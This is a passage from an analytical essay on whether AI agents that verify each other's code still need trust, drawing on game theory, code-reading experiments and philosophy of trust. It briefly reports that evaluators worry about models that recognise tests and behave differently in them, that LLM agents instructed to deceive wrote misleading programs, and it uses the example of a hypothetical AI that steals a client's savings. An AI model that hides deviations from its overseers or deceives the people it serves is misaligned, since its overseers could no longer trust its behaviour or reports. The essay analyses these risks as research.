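This supports the fallback that Soares and Yudkowsky suggest, in which AIs redesign themselves to be legible. Rice's theorem is no obstacle to agents that want others to read them, but choosing what to prove remains difficult. If the grain trader proves that his program ships whenever hers does, he has proved nothing about whether the grain is mouldy. Much of the early work on proof-carrying code proved only that a program stays within its own part of the computer's memory, which falls far short of proving that an agent is honest.

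A bigger difficulty is that today's most capable AI systems are neural networks. The rule about when to ship takes up a few identifiable lines in a written program, but in a network it may be spread over billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Joey Marcellino objected on the forum LessWrong that the "source code" of a superintelligence would probably be a network too, and that proving things about it might take more computation than anyone has. A commenter replied that superintelligences far into rapid self-improvement might no longer be built that way. Duclaux and colleagues, writing in late 2026, list the gap between the small programs in their theorems and large language models as one of the main remaining obstacles. They hope that mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a network compute, will help.

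An agent could avoid the difficulty by putting a short program, rather than its network, in charge of the shipment. It could attach a proof to the program and run it on attested hardware, so the salt trader would only have to read the program. The network that wrote the program could still do other things, though.

### Can anything outside the code undo it?

Suppose the grain trader's program works as he said it would, and the carts leave on time. He could also own another program that hires riders to bring them back, and reading the first program might not reveal the second.

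Attestation can show that a given piece of code is running. The salt trader would need to know about every computer the other agent can use to be sure that he isn't running code elsewhere that works against it. She could ask him to use his spare computing power on a long task whose result she can check, leaving none to run such code, but she would need to know how much computing power he had to start with.

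Copies raise the same problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses hardware guarantees that would prevent covert copying of a model and keep controls on it in force when it moves to new machines. These could work for a model that has always been kept on such hardware, but they would not affect a copy somebody made before the model was moved onto it.

Later changes are easier to deal with, at least in part. A measurement taken at launch shows the salt trader what was running then, but the grain trader might shut that program down an hour later and start another. She can ask for a fresh measurement just before she ships. He can also bind himself more firmly by giving the attested program the only key to his warehouse, so that replacing the program would not get him the grain. But she cannot learn by reading code whether it is the only key, because that is a fact about the warehouse.

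Premise 2 is therefore more plausible for a narrow promise than for a whole agent. Two superintelligent agents that want to make a deal could probably write a small program that carries it out and let each other verify it. Ruling out everything else either agent might do would take something closer to surveillance of the world, and greater intelligence would make agents better at hiding things as well as finding them.

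### What happens when a change goes unseen

The grain trader might pass every check the salt trader knows how to make and still be able to cheat. Duclaux and colleagues proved what follows from such incomplete inspection, using a model in which a program receives a signal instead of the other program's text. The signal is a list of probabilities for which program it is facing, and τ(p) denotes the signal that program p gives the other side. Under full transparency, τ(p) puts all the probability on p. If τ(p) is the same for every p, inspection reveals nothing.

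A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for every program p it could submit, every signal μ its program could receive and every move x, there is a program r such that

- τ(r) = τ(p), so the other side cannot tell r from p, and
- r plays x when it receives μ.

The theorem applies to players who each submit one definite program instead of choosing one at random. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the base game. So both traders keep their goods, as they would if neither could read the other's code.

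Suppose both traders ship in some equilibrium. By assumption, the salt trader could submit a different program that keeps the salt but looks the same to the other trader's program. That program would receive the same signal as before and still ship, so she would get 4 instead of 3. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium. The same reasoning rules out any outcome in which a player could do better by changing only its own move. Every Nash equilibrium of the base game remains an equilibrium, just as it does when programs can read each other completely.

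In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player whose deviations can't be detected is enough to prevent cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues show that in any equilibrium, such a player must be making the best reply to the other's move. If that player is the salt trader, she keeps her salt. The grain trader would then get 0 by shipping, but he can always get at least 1 with a program that keeps the grain, so he keeps it too.

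This theorem also applies when an agent tests a program instead of reading it. If the salt trader only runs her counterpart's program on test cases, he can change what it does in every other case without her noticing. Tests deter him only if his program cannot distinguish the real exchange from a test. Duclaux and colleagues point out that AI developers have the same worry about models that recognise when they are being evaluated.

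Inspection can still work, however, when it is far from perfect. Shipping costs a trader 1 and brings the other 3. Let d be the increase in the grain trader's chance of shipping when the salt trader submits a program that ships instead of one that keeps. The salt trader gives up 1 by shipping and gains 3d on average, so she should ship if d is more than 1/3. If deviations are undetectable, d is 0. Suppose the grain trader's program ships exactly when it judges that hers will, and judges correctly with probability q whichever kind hers is. Then d is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, so q has to be more than 2/3. But q is his program's accuracy on the most misleading program she can write, which may be much lower than its accuracy on ordinary ones.

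Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments on cases between full transparency and none. They used a library of eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, a constant cooperator and a constant defector, and subtracted 1 from each of the traders' payoffs. With full transparency, the game had three kinds of equilibrium. Everybody cooperates in the first, everybody defects in the second, and in the third the players choose among programs at random and both cooperate 11 times in 18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, players chose DUPOC with probability at least 1/9. The researchers then simulated populations in which programs that earned more than the average became more common. Every population that started with the eight programs ended in full cooperation, as did 97.5% of those that started with a library of ten.

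Next they made the signals less precise. Each program received the probabilities that its opponent was each of the eight programs, based on how similar the programs were in either behaviour or text. It cooperated if the total probability of facing a program it would cooperate with was at least α, which they call the caution parameter. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed, and raised it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

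Full cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With α at 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 there was a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more transparency. With α at 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough when the signals were about behaviour, and 0.07 when they were about text. With α at 1, full cooperation required full transparency.

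These numbers are encouraging for premise 2, since agents may not need to read each other completely. But the eight programs were fixed in advance, so no player could write a new one to look like a cooperator, as someone who wanted to cheat would try to do.

### How agents have done at reading each other

*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) describes the first open test of programs that could read each other's source code. LessWrong users submitted 21 programs, and each played one round against each of the others after receiving its opponent's code. The top three programs ignored that code and chose their moves at random. The winner, by Margaret Sy, was biased towards defecting.

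Luck had a large effect on this result, which people often cite as proof that reading code did not help. Three entries behaved identically, cooperating with everyone, and scored 24, 28 and 26. When a commenter reran the tournament 100 times, Sy's program fell to third place on average and the other two random programs to sixth and seventh. The new leaders were not good evidence for the value of inspection either. Quinn's program cooperated only with the three constant cooperators. It also waited nine seconds before defecting, so that an opponent that ran it twice would run out of time. The runner-up, by a user called selbram, would cooperate with opponents that simulated it properly. Selbram had expected many such opponents, but in the original tournament the program defected against everybody.

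Other entries read their opponents' code and drew the wrong conclusion. One, SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot, cooperated with selbram's program because that program's code contained the word "quine" (a program that prints its own text). It came last in both the original tournament and the reruns. Commenters thought the serious competitors had prepared for opponents as elaborate as their own programs and neglected the simple ones that made up much of the field.

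Language models read code much better than those programs did. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the comments and strategy names removed, and 84% of the time with every name in the code replaced by a meaningless string, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by their labels. Models did worse on strategies that involved randomness.

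That is well above the two-thirds the traders would need. But the people who wrote these strategies for a public library were not trying to fool a reader. And the question was how the strategies treat a player that always cooperates, while a trader needs to know how the other program will treat her own program.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had two agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs over ten rounds. After the first round, each agent saw the other's previous program before writing a new one. Each program also received its current opponent's code while it ran. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents wrote programs meant to mislead, but did not do much better than their opponents.

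The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first round and much less after that. Instead, the agents read the code themselves between rounds and wrote programs that responded to the opponent's moves. About 90% of the later programs showed some reaction to the opponent's previous program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and ended up close to tit for tat. Each program played ten turns of the game, so tit for tat could sustain cooperation even if neither agent read the other's code. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models can read and respond to each other's strategies than that reading code made them cooperate.

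In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) had players submit strategies in ordinary prose instead of code. He argues that what one agent knows about another's strategy is, in practice, a summary of what it has found out. In each encounter, one player reads the other's strategy, then either shares a sum equally or takes all of it. The other player has no choice to make. A language model reads both strategies and applies the deciding player's. Among nine strategies, the one that shared with exactly those who would share with it scored highest. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last.

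A model can recognise the same strategy in different words, so an extra space doesn't defeat it as it would a program that compares texts. But it sometimes misreads. With Glass's payoffs, a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one, so it loses much more when others misread its document than when it misjudges theirs. This gives players a strong reason to write clearly. They also couldn't lie about their strategies, because the model acted on the same document that the other side read. The game assumes that the text shown is the text that runs, which is the first thing the salt trader has to establish.

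What about networks that respond directly to each other's parameters, without words or proofs? Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, studied a simple version. Each player i chooses a number θ_i, and cooperates with probability σ(θ_i + γθ_j), where θ_j is the other player's number and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The coupling γ is how strongly a player's behaviour responds to the other's parameter. Each player then repeatedly adjusts its own number in whichever direction raises its own payoff. Starting near even odds, the players move towards cooperation if γ is greater than

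γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S),

where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for a lone defector and S for a lone cooperator. With the traders' payoffs this is (4 + 1 − 3 − 0) / (3 + 4 − 1 − 0) = 1/3, the same threshold as before and for the same reason.

Todorov and colleagues then let the players learn how strongly to respond to each other, using small neural networks. Players that started out responsive enough learned to cooperate, but those that started out unresponsive often failed to, although their networks were capable of it. So agents that could benefit from reading each other may not learn to do so, at least through small selfish adjustments. A superintelligent agent that can reason about the game might see the benefit directly.

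### Predicting each other without the code

An agent might not need to read another's code if it could predict the other agent well enough from its past conduct. Greater intelligence does not remove all the limits on such prediction, though the argument's defenders sometimes imagine superintelligent agents that model each other exactly.

Suppose the grain trader wants to catch the salt trader on one of two roads to collect a debt, and she wants to avoid him. If she can predict his choice, she takes the other road, and if he can predict hers, he takes the same one. They cannot both succeed, so they cannot both predict perfectly, however clever they are. Each would sensibly choose a road at random, and then even the best prediction would be right only half the time.

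When the agents' interests are closer, prediction can fail because it never ends, as when two programs each start by running the other. Programs that stop simulating at random avoid this, but someone has to build them to do so. Glass notes a related problem with the rule "share if and only if they would share with me". If two players follow it, they could both share or both take, and reasoning about what each thinks about the other can't determine which will happen.

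Verifying what another agent will do is harder when both agents are equally able. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it will defect against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. In a sound proof system the search must fail, because finding the proof would make the program cooperate and the proof's conclusion false. The program therefore defects, but no proof of at most k symbols can show this, because the program would have found it. A reader with the same limit cannot prove what the program will do, although a reader with a larger limit can.

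Perhaps the agents could settle for learning about each other gradually. The salt trader could list the strategies the grain trader might be using, give each a probability, and update the probabilities as she watches him trade. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that if two players in a repeated game do this, and each chooses the best reply to what it believes, their predictions become accurate and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. This requires each player's beliefs to contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that they give positive probability to the strategy the other is really using.

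That condition is hard to meet. If her list contains only simple strategies, her best reply to the whole list will usually be more complicated than anything on it. The grain trader is in the same position, so if he uses the same list, neither player's real strategy is on the other's list. A longer list makes the best replies more complicated too. Even a list of every strategy a computer can carry out is not enough, because no computer can carry out the best reply to the whole list.

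In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein found a list that works. It contains the strategies that a program can carry out with the help of a *reflective oracle*, an imagined device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the device themselves. The device may answer at random when any definite answer would make itself false, as with the two roads. The list includes the best replies to beliefs about the strategies on it, so two players who use those replies can each have the other on their list. No real computer can be a reflective oracle. A computer can approximate one increasingly well, but no one can know at a given moment that the approximation is already right.

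Such a device would remove only the traders' ignorance of each other. If they met once and each chose without seeing the other's choice, even an exact prediction of what the grain trader would do would give the salt trader no reason to hand over the salt, and both would keep their goods.

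## Trust: whether certainty leaves any need for it

Suppose all the salt trader's checks succeed. She knows which program the grain trader is running, has a proof that it will send the grain if she sends the salt, and has ruled out tricks outside the program. If trust means relying on someone without having verified that they will do their part, her reliance on him is no longer trust.

Premise 3 therefore looks true of trust by definition. But philosophers and social scientists define trust in different ways, and under one of their definitions, an agent that could read its partner's mind would be better at trusting.

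### Four accounts of trust

In *The Sociology of Secrecy and of Secret Societies*, the sociologist Georg Simmel (1906) described confidence in someone as a hypothesis about their future conduct that is sure enough to act on. If we knew nothing about them, we would have no basis for trust, and "the possession of full knowledge does away with the need of trusting". How much we need to know depends on what we are doing together. A merchant who sells grain or oil needs to know only that the buyer can pay, but if he makes the buyer his business partner, he also needs to know the man's moral standards, what he is like to work with, and whether he is daring or cautious.

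In a footnote, Simmel set aside one person's faith in another, which doesn't depend on evidence and can survive proof that the other person doesn't deserve it. He doubted that this faith exists in a pure form outside religion, but suspected that ordinary confidence contains a little of it.

The political scientist Russell Hardin treated trust as a belief about the other person's interests. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), he writes that I trust you because I think it is in your interest to take my interests seriously (quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records). You value our relationship and want it to continue, so your interests come to include mine. Hardin called this *encapsulated interest*. The salt trader would trust a regular supplier in this sense if she thought he looked after her because he wanted her business next year.

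The philosopher Annette Baier argues in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trusting someone means relying on their goodwill. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habits and not his goodwill. Baier first defines trust as accepted vulnerability to ill will that is possible but not expected. She adds that we usually give the people we trust some discretion over how to look after what we leave with them. But a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents trusted her to do, however kindly she meant it.

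The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports objections to Baier's account. We seem to trust strangers without assuming that they wish us well, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Most philosophers agree with Baier that trust is more than reliance, but disagree about what else it requires.

Toshio and Midori Yamagishi distinguished trust from assurance in *Trust and Commitment in the United States and Japan* (1994). They defined assurance as seeing that a partner's incentives will lead them to cooperate, and trust as a tendency to think well of a partner when information is incomplete. They tested their theory by surveying 1,136 Japanese and 501 Americans. The Americans trusted people in general more, while the Japanese saw more use in dealing with others through personal relations. The Yamagishis argued that lasting relationships provide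 assurance, so people who have them depend less on thinking well of strangers. A comparison of two countries can't establish this explanation, but the results fit the idea that people with enough assurance can manage with less trust.

### Proof of what the partner will do

Suppose the salt trader's proof shows only that the grain trader's program will send the grain, not why he chose that program. He may wish her well, or he may despise her and have written the program because she would not trade with him otherwise.

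On Simmel's account, she does not need to trust him about this shipment, though she would need to if she made him her business partner. The Yamagishis would call what she has assurance, and she has more of it than people usually get from looking at each other's incentives.

On Baier's account, an agent that has read another's source code relies on it without trusting it, as Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits. Baier gave a closer example in her 1991 Tanner Lectures. A man has arranged for his bank to send someone the same flowers every birthday. The recipient can count on the flowers unless the bank collapses, but if she said she trusted him to remember, she would be speaking ironically.

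Baier also discusses a John Updike story in which a father persuades his three-year-old son to jump into a swimming pool and then fails to catch him. The mother slaps the father. The boy grows up trusting his father and distrusting his mother, although she reliably attacks anyone who endangers him. Baier compares her reliability to that of a "well-programmed robot" and argues that trustworthiness is more than mechanical dependability.

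Hardin's account gives the same answer. It requires the salt trader to believe that the grain trader takes the salt trader's interests into account. A proof can turn a belief into a certainty, but this proof doesn't show that the grain trader does so. *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, a chapter in a book that Hardin edited, cites his example of someone holding a gun to another person's head. The gunman knows that the victim has an overwhelming interest in obeying, but he does not trust the victim. The grain trader's program similarly leaves him no choice about the grain, although he, unlike the victim, agreed to it.

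So premise 3 holds for a single proven bargain on all four accounts. The salt trader doesn't need to trust the grain trader to send the grain, and the proof gives her no reason to trust him about anything else.

### Proof of why the partner will do it

Now suppose she can also read what the grain trader values. His program could take her into account simply by adding a fraction w of her payoff to his own before choosing. In the traders' Prisoner's Dilemma, shipping lowers his payoff by 1 and raises hers by 3, whatever she does. He will therefore ship if 3w is greater than 1, or w is greater than 1/3. If she proves that w is 1/2, she knows that he will ship and that he does it partly for her benefit.

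This tells her something about how the program will act in situations the bargain doesn't mention. If a flood closes the road, a program that promises only to send carts along it will do nothing more. A program that gives her payoff half the weight of its own will look for another route and use it if the total cost of sending the grain that way is less than half what the grain is worth to her.

On Hardin's account, reading motives would make trust perfectly accurate. A customer who could read a grain trader's motives would see how much he values her future business, and so how far it is in his interest to look after her interests. She would never trust a partner who had no such interest, or distrust one who did.

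The philosopher Lawrence Becker objected that trust of Hardin's kind is ultimately indistinguishable from knowledge and power. *Trust, Distrust, and Power* replies that this is too simple, because we often know other people's interests, or have power over them, without trusting them. But Becker's objection is harder to answer when the knowledge is complete. The salt trader knows the grain trader's interests and acts on what she knows, and it isn't clear what calling this trust would add. Even if we call it knowledge instead, each trader still looks after the other because they want to keep dealing, which is the relationship Hardin described.

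Reading motives could also end relationships that had been working well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employer who treats the women working for him well, but only because he wants to keep them around for his sexual daydreams. He seems to count as trustworthy on Hardin's account, because he wants the relationship to continue and serves most of their interests. If the women could read his mind, they would know his reason and would not consider him trustworthy.

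Baier holds that trust requires that ill will be possible, and a proof of goodwill rules ill will out. *The Moral Weight of Trust*, an essay from the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America, quotes a 1992 article in which she says that only those with limited knowledge of others, and usually even less control over them, can trust them. She accepted that an all-knowing and all-powerful God could therefore trust no one. A superintelligent agent that had proved its partner's goodwill would be in a similar position, at least towards that partner.

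But an agent that is certain of its partner's good will might still have to give that partner discretion, which Baier also considered part of trust. When the road floods, the grain trader could hire boats, wait for the water to fall, or sell the grain elsewhere and send silver. The salt trader may be certain that he will do what he thinks best for them both, and still not know what that will be or whether his judgement is good. She is still vulnerable to his mistakes, though no longer to his malice. The father in Updike's story meant well and made a mistake. Baier finds it understandable that the boy went on trusting him, and says that incompetence is easier to remedy than ill will.

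If the salt trader could work out in advance how the man she deals with would respond to every flood, she would not have to rely on his judgement. But she would be doing his thinking for him, and one reason to deal with another agent is that it can handle things you haven't thought about.

She could instead insist on a program with no discretion, which follows a rule simple enough for her to verify. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) described how Britain tried this with people, setting its schools and hospitals detailed targets to make them accountable. The targets gave schools a reason to choose easier examinations, and hospitals a reason to favour whichever procedures shortened waiting lists fastest. The officials who devised the targets knew these were only substitutes for good teaching and good medicine. Superintelligent agents could probably state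 what they want more precisely and prove more about it, but they could still verify only a promise that one of them had managed to write down.

People also use trust to change each other. Parents may lend their teenager the car, knowing that the teenager may well misuse it, in the hope that this will make the teenager more responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this therapeutic trust. If the parents could read the teenager's mind, they might learn whether this would work, but they would still have to lend the car. This kind of trust could remain useful among agents that learn from how others treat them, unless they had a quicker way to change themselves.

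### When checking costs something

So far the salt trader's checks have taken no time or computing power. In practice they would take some of both, and even a small amount changes what the traders do.

Suppose she is considering a bigger deal, in which she pays the grain trader in advance for a winter's supply. If he is honest, the deal is worth 10 to her and 2 to him. If he cheats without her noticing, she loses 20 and he earns 5. She can check his program first, at a cost of 1. If she finds that it would cheat, she calls off the deal and he gets nothing. He has to choose his program without knowing whether she will check it. Her payoff comes first in each pair.

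| | Grain trader honest | Grain trader cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Relies without checking** | 10, 2 | −20, 5 |
| **Checks first** | 9, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **Refuses to deal** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If she knew he would be honest, she would save money by not checking. But if he knew she wouldn't check, he would cheat. If she always checked, he would always be honest, so checking would waste money. They can trade in equilibrium only if both are somewhat unpredictable.

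Let p be the probability that he cheats. If she relies on him without checking, she can expect

10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p,

and if she checks, she can expect

9(1 − p) − p = 9 − 10p.

These are equal when p is 1/20, or 5%. If he cheated less often than that, she would never check, and if he cheated more often, she would never rely on him without checking. Let q be the probability that she checks. He earns 2 by being honest and expects 5(1 − q) by cheating, and these are equal when q is 0.6.

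In equilibrium, he cheats 5% of the time and she checks 60% of the time. She relies on him without checking in the other 40% of deals, and he cheats her in one in 20 of those. (The 5% could also describe a market in which one program in 20 is a cheat.) She gets 8.5 on average, compared with the 10 she would get from an honest partner she didn't need to check. She loses 0.6 to the cost of checking, 0.3 to deals she calls off and 0.6 to deals in which he cheats her.

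When she doesn't check, she is betting on him at odds she knows. This is trust by the ordinary definition, because he could let her down and she hasn't made sure that he won't. It is also trust by Simmel's definition, because her hypothesis about him is sure enough to act on. It isn't trust by Baier's definition, which requires her to rely on his goodwill, or by Hardin's, which requires him to have an interest in how she does. She doesn't have what the Yamagishis call assurance either, because his incentives are evenly balanced.

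If checking cost her less, she would still check 60% of the time, but he would cheat less often. He cheats with probability c/20 when a check costs c, so at a cost of 0.1 he would cheat in only 0.5% of deals. She checks just often enough to make cheating no better for him than honesty, so her rate of checking depends on his payoffs. If he lost 5 whenever she caught him cheating, she would need to check only 30% of the time. If checking cost her more than about 6.7, she would do better to refuse the deal.

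In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) proved that this pattern is general. In their games, one player can pay to simulate the other and learn what it will do. In their main example, Alice is considering letting a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. An honest AI would earn $25,000 each for her and the company, while a dishonest one would take all $150,000 of savings and profit. Simulating the AI costs $7,000. In the equilibrium where they do business, the company makes its AI dishonest 7% of the time, and Alice simulates it five times in six and otherwise relies on it blindly. As simulation gets cheaper, the simulating player's strategy changes only at a limited number of critical costs, while the other player's strategy changes in proportion to the cost.

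They also proved that if mistrust of the player being simulated is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation that takes little enough effort creates an equilibrium that is better for both players. But the players may not reach it. Alice's game and the grain deal each have another equilibrium, in which one side would probably cheat and the other refuses to deal and doesn't check. In the grain deal, this happens if the first side would cheat at least 90% of the time.

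Simulation can even make both players worse off. In another example, two people can start a business that would bring them 100 each, but one of them would keep his share in an account protected by a four-letter password. If his partner could easily simulate him, she could learn the password and take the money. He can foresee this, so he turns down the business and neither gets the 100. Even if inspection spares her from having to trust him, he still has to trust her with whatever she finds.

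The salt trader could stop gambling if she could see the grain trader's commitment at no cost. Kovařík and colleagues show that a player who is paid to simulate always does so, which means the other player in effect commits publicly before the simulator moves. The grain trader would choose honesty, because it would earn him 2 and cheating would earn him nothing. Programs that read each other for free, as in the program game, are in this position.

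*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) points out that someone who wants others to trust his robot could make it easier to understand or pay part of the cost of simulating it. In the grain deal, he would have little reason to do either, because he earns 2 on average whether she sees his commitment or gambles. Only she would gain, by 1.5. He would pay for the check only if she would otherwise refuse to deal.

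She could also solve the problem with a commitment of her own. Suppose he can read her program and sees that it checks a random 61% of deals, though he can't tell which ones. Cheating would earn him 5 × 0.39 = 1.95 on average, less than the 2 he earns by being honest, so he is always honest. She gets 10 − 0.61 = 9.39, more than the 8.5 she had before. Her program has to bind her, because otherwise she would be tempted to stop checking once he became reliable. She still leaves 39% of deals unchecked, but she now has what the Yamagishis call assurance, because his incentives favour honesty.

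### Does trust only move somewhere else?

The salt trader's proof depends on a proof system, a proof-checking program, and the chip that reports what the grain trader is running. According to one objection, she has therefore only moved her trust from the grain trader to whoever made these three things.

O'Neill argues that guarantees in general depend on trust. Auditors check accounts, examiners mark students and police investigate crimes, but we still need to know whether they are trustworthy. In the fuller text of her lecture, which the BBC published, she says that a longer chain of guarantees is no better than a short one unless it ends in a trusted source. Thompson's corrupt compiler is an example, because even people who read the source code carefully still relied on whoever built the compiler.

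O'Neill also gives an exception, which is that we don't have to take it on trust that 5 × 11 = 55. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* similarly reports that many philosophers hold that relying on a chair to bear our weight, or on the weather to stay fine, is not trust. On Baier's account, this is because a chair has neither good nor ill will, so it can't betray anyone, even if it breaks.

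The objection therefore depends on whether someone could have chosen to make a given part of the check fail. If the axioms of the proof system contradicted each other, the salt trader's proof would be worthless, but nobody would have betrayed her. The program that checks proofs has an author who could have cheated. But it can be short enough for the trader to read or write herself, and she can use Wheeler's method to test the compiler.

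The objection is right about the chip. It may stop working, as a chair may break, but its maker could also have kept a copy of the key or built in a way to sign false reports.

That may still be an improvement. The chipmaker probably has no interest in one shipment of salt, and it would lose a lot of business if customers discovered it had cheated. She could also ask for reports from two chips by rival makers. But a dishonest chipmaker could deceive every trader who relies on its chips, not just the people who deal with one grain trader.

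People already rely on distant institutions in this way. In *AI and Trust* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier says he trusts an airline to provide trained and rested pilots more than he trusts the particular pilot, and trusts health codes more than the cooks in a restaurant. He calls this social trust and says it amounts to reliability and predictability, which makes it closer to assurance than to Baier's trust. It works between strangers and in very large societies, but systems like these have to follow rules and ignore most of the context, so they are less flexible than a friend.

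Superintelligent agents could shorten the chain by building their own tools, since relying on a tool you made yourself isn't trusting anyone else. O'Neill says we need trust because all guarantees are incomplete, and such agents might make theirs nearly complete. If they still depended on an outside chipmaker, they would probably be relying on its wish to keep its customers. Hardin could call that trust, because the chipmaker would have its own reason to look after their interests, but Baier would call it only reliance.

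## Reputation and costly signals

A trader whose conduct others hear about has a reason to be honest, because dishonesty could lose them future business. Reputation can therefore support cooperation even between strangers who will never deal with each other again.

### How reputation supports cooperation

Suppose traders play the Prisoner's Dilemma with a new partner each time, and ship unless they know that the partner has cheated before. Let q be the chance that a partner knows a trader's record. An honest trader gets 3 from each deal with others like her. A habitual cheat gets 4 from partners who don't know his record and 1 from those who do, so he can expect

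4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q.

This is less than 3 when q is more than 1/3. In general, q must exceed the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain, a rule that *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) derives for evolving populations. The same threshold applied to inspection, but reputation works more slowly. A cheat's first victim loses the goods, and only later partners can refuse to deal with him, whereas a program that reads his code can refuse the first time.

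Reputation also depends on gossip, which can be unfair. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes several rules for judging what people do. Under the simplest, anyone who defects gets a bad name, so the salt trader would damage her own reputation by refusing to ship to a known cheat. Under a better one, the gossips also consider whom she refused, so she can punish cheats and keep her good name.

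In a large community, nobody can keep track of everyone. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) showed that a central record can be enough to keep trade honest, even if any two traders rarely meet. In its model, merchants ask a private judge about a partner before making a deal. A merchant who asked and was then cheated can appeal to the judge, who may award damages. Nobody can force the cheat to pay, but the judge records any unpaid judgment, and future partners will hear of it. According to Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* (2025), merchants who don't ask are constantly cheated in this equilibrium. The equilibrium lasts only if future business is valuable enough compared with what a merchant can gain by cheating today. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) dispute that private judges sustained trade at the medieval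 Champagne fairs, which inspired the model, but the model's logic doesn't depend on whether they did.

Agents that can read each other's code need reputation much less. A trader's past conduct is evidence of how he makes decisions, and his code shows that directly. The code also shows why he refused a deal, so others can tell whether he was punishing a cheater or cheating. And if he has verifiably committed to shipping the goods, his partner doesn't need the threat of lost business to make him do it.

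A good record is also weaker evidence about a program than about a person. The grain trader's program may have behaved well for ten years, but he could replace it tonight. He could also start a copy of a dishonest program under a new name.

### How a costly signal separates two kinds of merchant

A merchant with no track record can still send a costly signal. Suppose customers will leave their silver with any merchant they believe is solvent, and their business is worth 10 to him whether or not he is. A stone counting-house costs a solvent merchant 4, but it costs a merchant close to bankruptcy 12 because he has to borrow at high interest rates. The solvent merchant gains 6 by building one, while the nearly bankrupt merchant would lose 2. Only solvent merchants build, so customers can infer that a merchant with a stone counting-house is solvent.

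Even a useless building separates the two merchants, as long as it costs the solvent one less than 10 and the other more. The solvent merchant therefore spends 4 to show customers that he is solvent, which they could have learned from his books. Overcoming Bias' *Toward Better Signals* notes that in simple models of signalling, people generally do too much of whatever they use as a signal.

A reader's comment on that post adds that a signal needn't be costly for those who have the quality. Owners can use their bank card and PIN with almost no effort, but an impostor would find them hard to get. The ideal signal would take no effort for anyone who has the quality and be impossible for anyone else to produce.

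An audit comes close to this. If an auditor charges 0.5 to check the books, the solvent merchant keeps 9.5 of his 10 instead of 6, and the bankrupt one can't pass however much he pays.

### Bostrom's argument that display may not last

In 2004, Bostrom used this point to question the hope that play, and perhaps even conscious minds, might survive in the distant future because they make good displays. People dance, joke and write poetry, and one evolutionary explanation is that these displays advertise qualities that others can't easily see, such as health, wealth or good allies. Technologically mature beings might keep such displays if they also needed to advertise themselves. Bostrom did not rule this out, but he gave three reasons to doubt it.

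Many displays in nature, like the peacock's tail, serve to attract mates. Uploaded human minds and AIs could reproduce by copying themselves, so they may have less need for such displays. They may also have better ways to inform each other about their qualities. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on designer suits and Rolex watches, and future auditing firms might verify a client's qualities by direct inspection. Faking an audit would still be expensive, but an honest client could pay much less for an audit than for a display.

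Bostrom's remaining reason is that many displays aren't worth having, so even if costly signals survived, they might have little value in themselves. For example, in the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, in the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of wealth.

The conclusion depends mostly on the auditing argument. Many displays have nothing to do with mating, such as the counting-house, which attracts customers. The potlatch gives us no reason to expect display to disappear, though we might miss it less if it did.

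Auditing could replace display better for some qualities than for others. An agent's honesty and skill are largely in its code, so another agent could read them there. Its wealth and alliances lie outside the code, so an auditor would have to inspect its assets and question its allies. Even auditors of code are only beginning to appear. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that institutions for checking whether AI works safely and as advertised have not kept pace with the technology.

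### Why agents might open their code unasked

Auditors need clients who agree to an audit. A classic result in economics suggests that most would, even if no law required it.

Suppose the quality of grain varies evenly from 0 to 100. Each seller knows the quality of his own grain and can prove it at no cost, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If no seller proves his quality, buyers pay 50. Anyone whose grain is better than 50 can then get more by proving it. Once those sellers do, buyers know the remaining grain is between 0 and 50, so they pay only 25 for it. Now everyone above 25 gains by proving it, which lowers the price of unproven grain to 12.5, and so on. After seven rounds, the only silent sellers are those with quality below 1.

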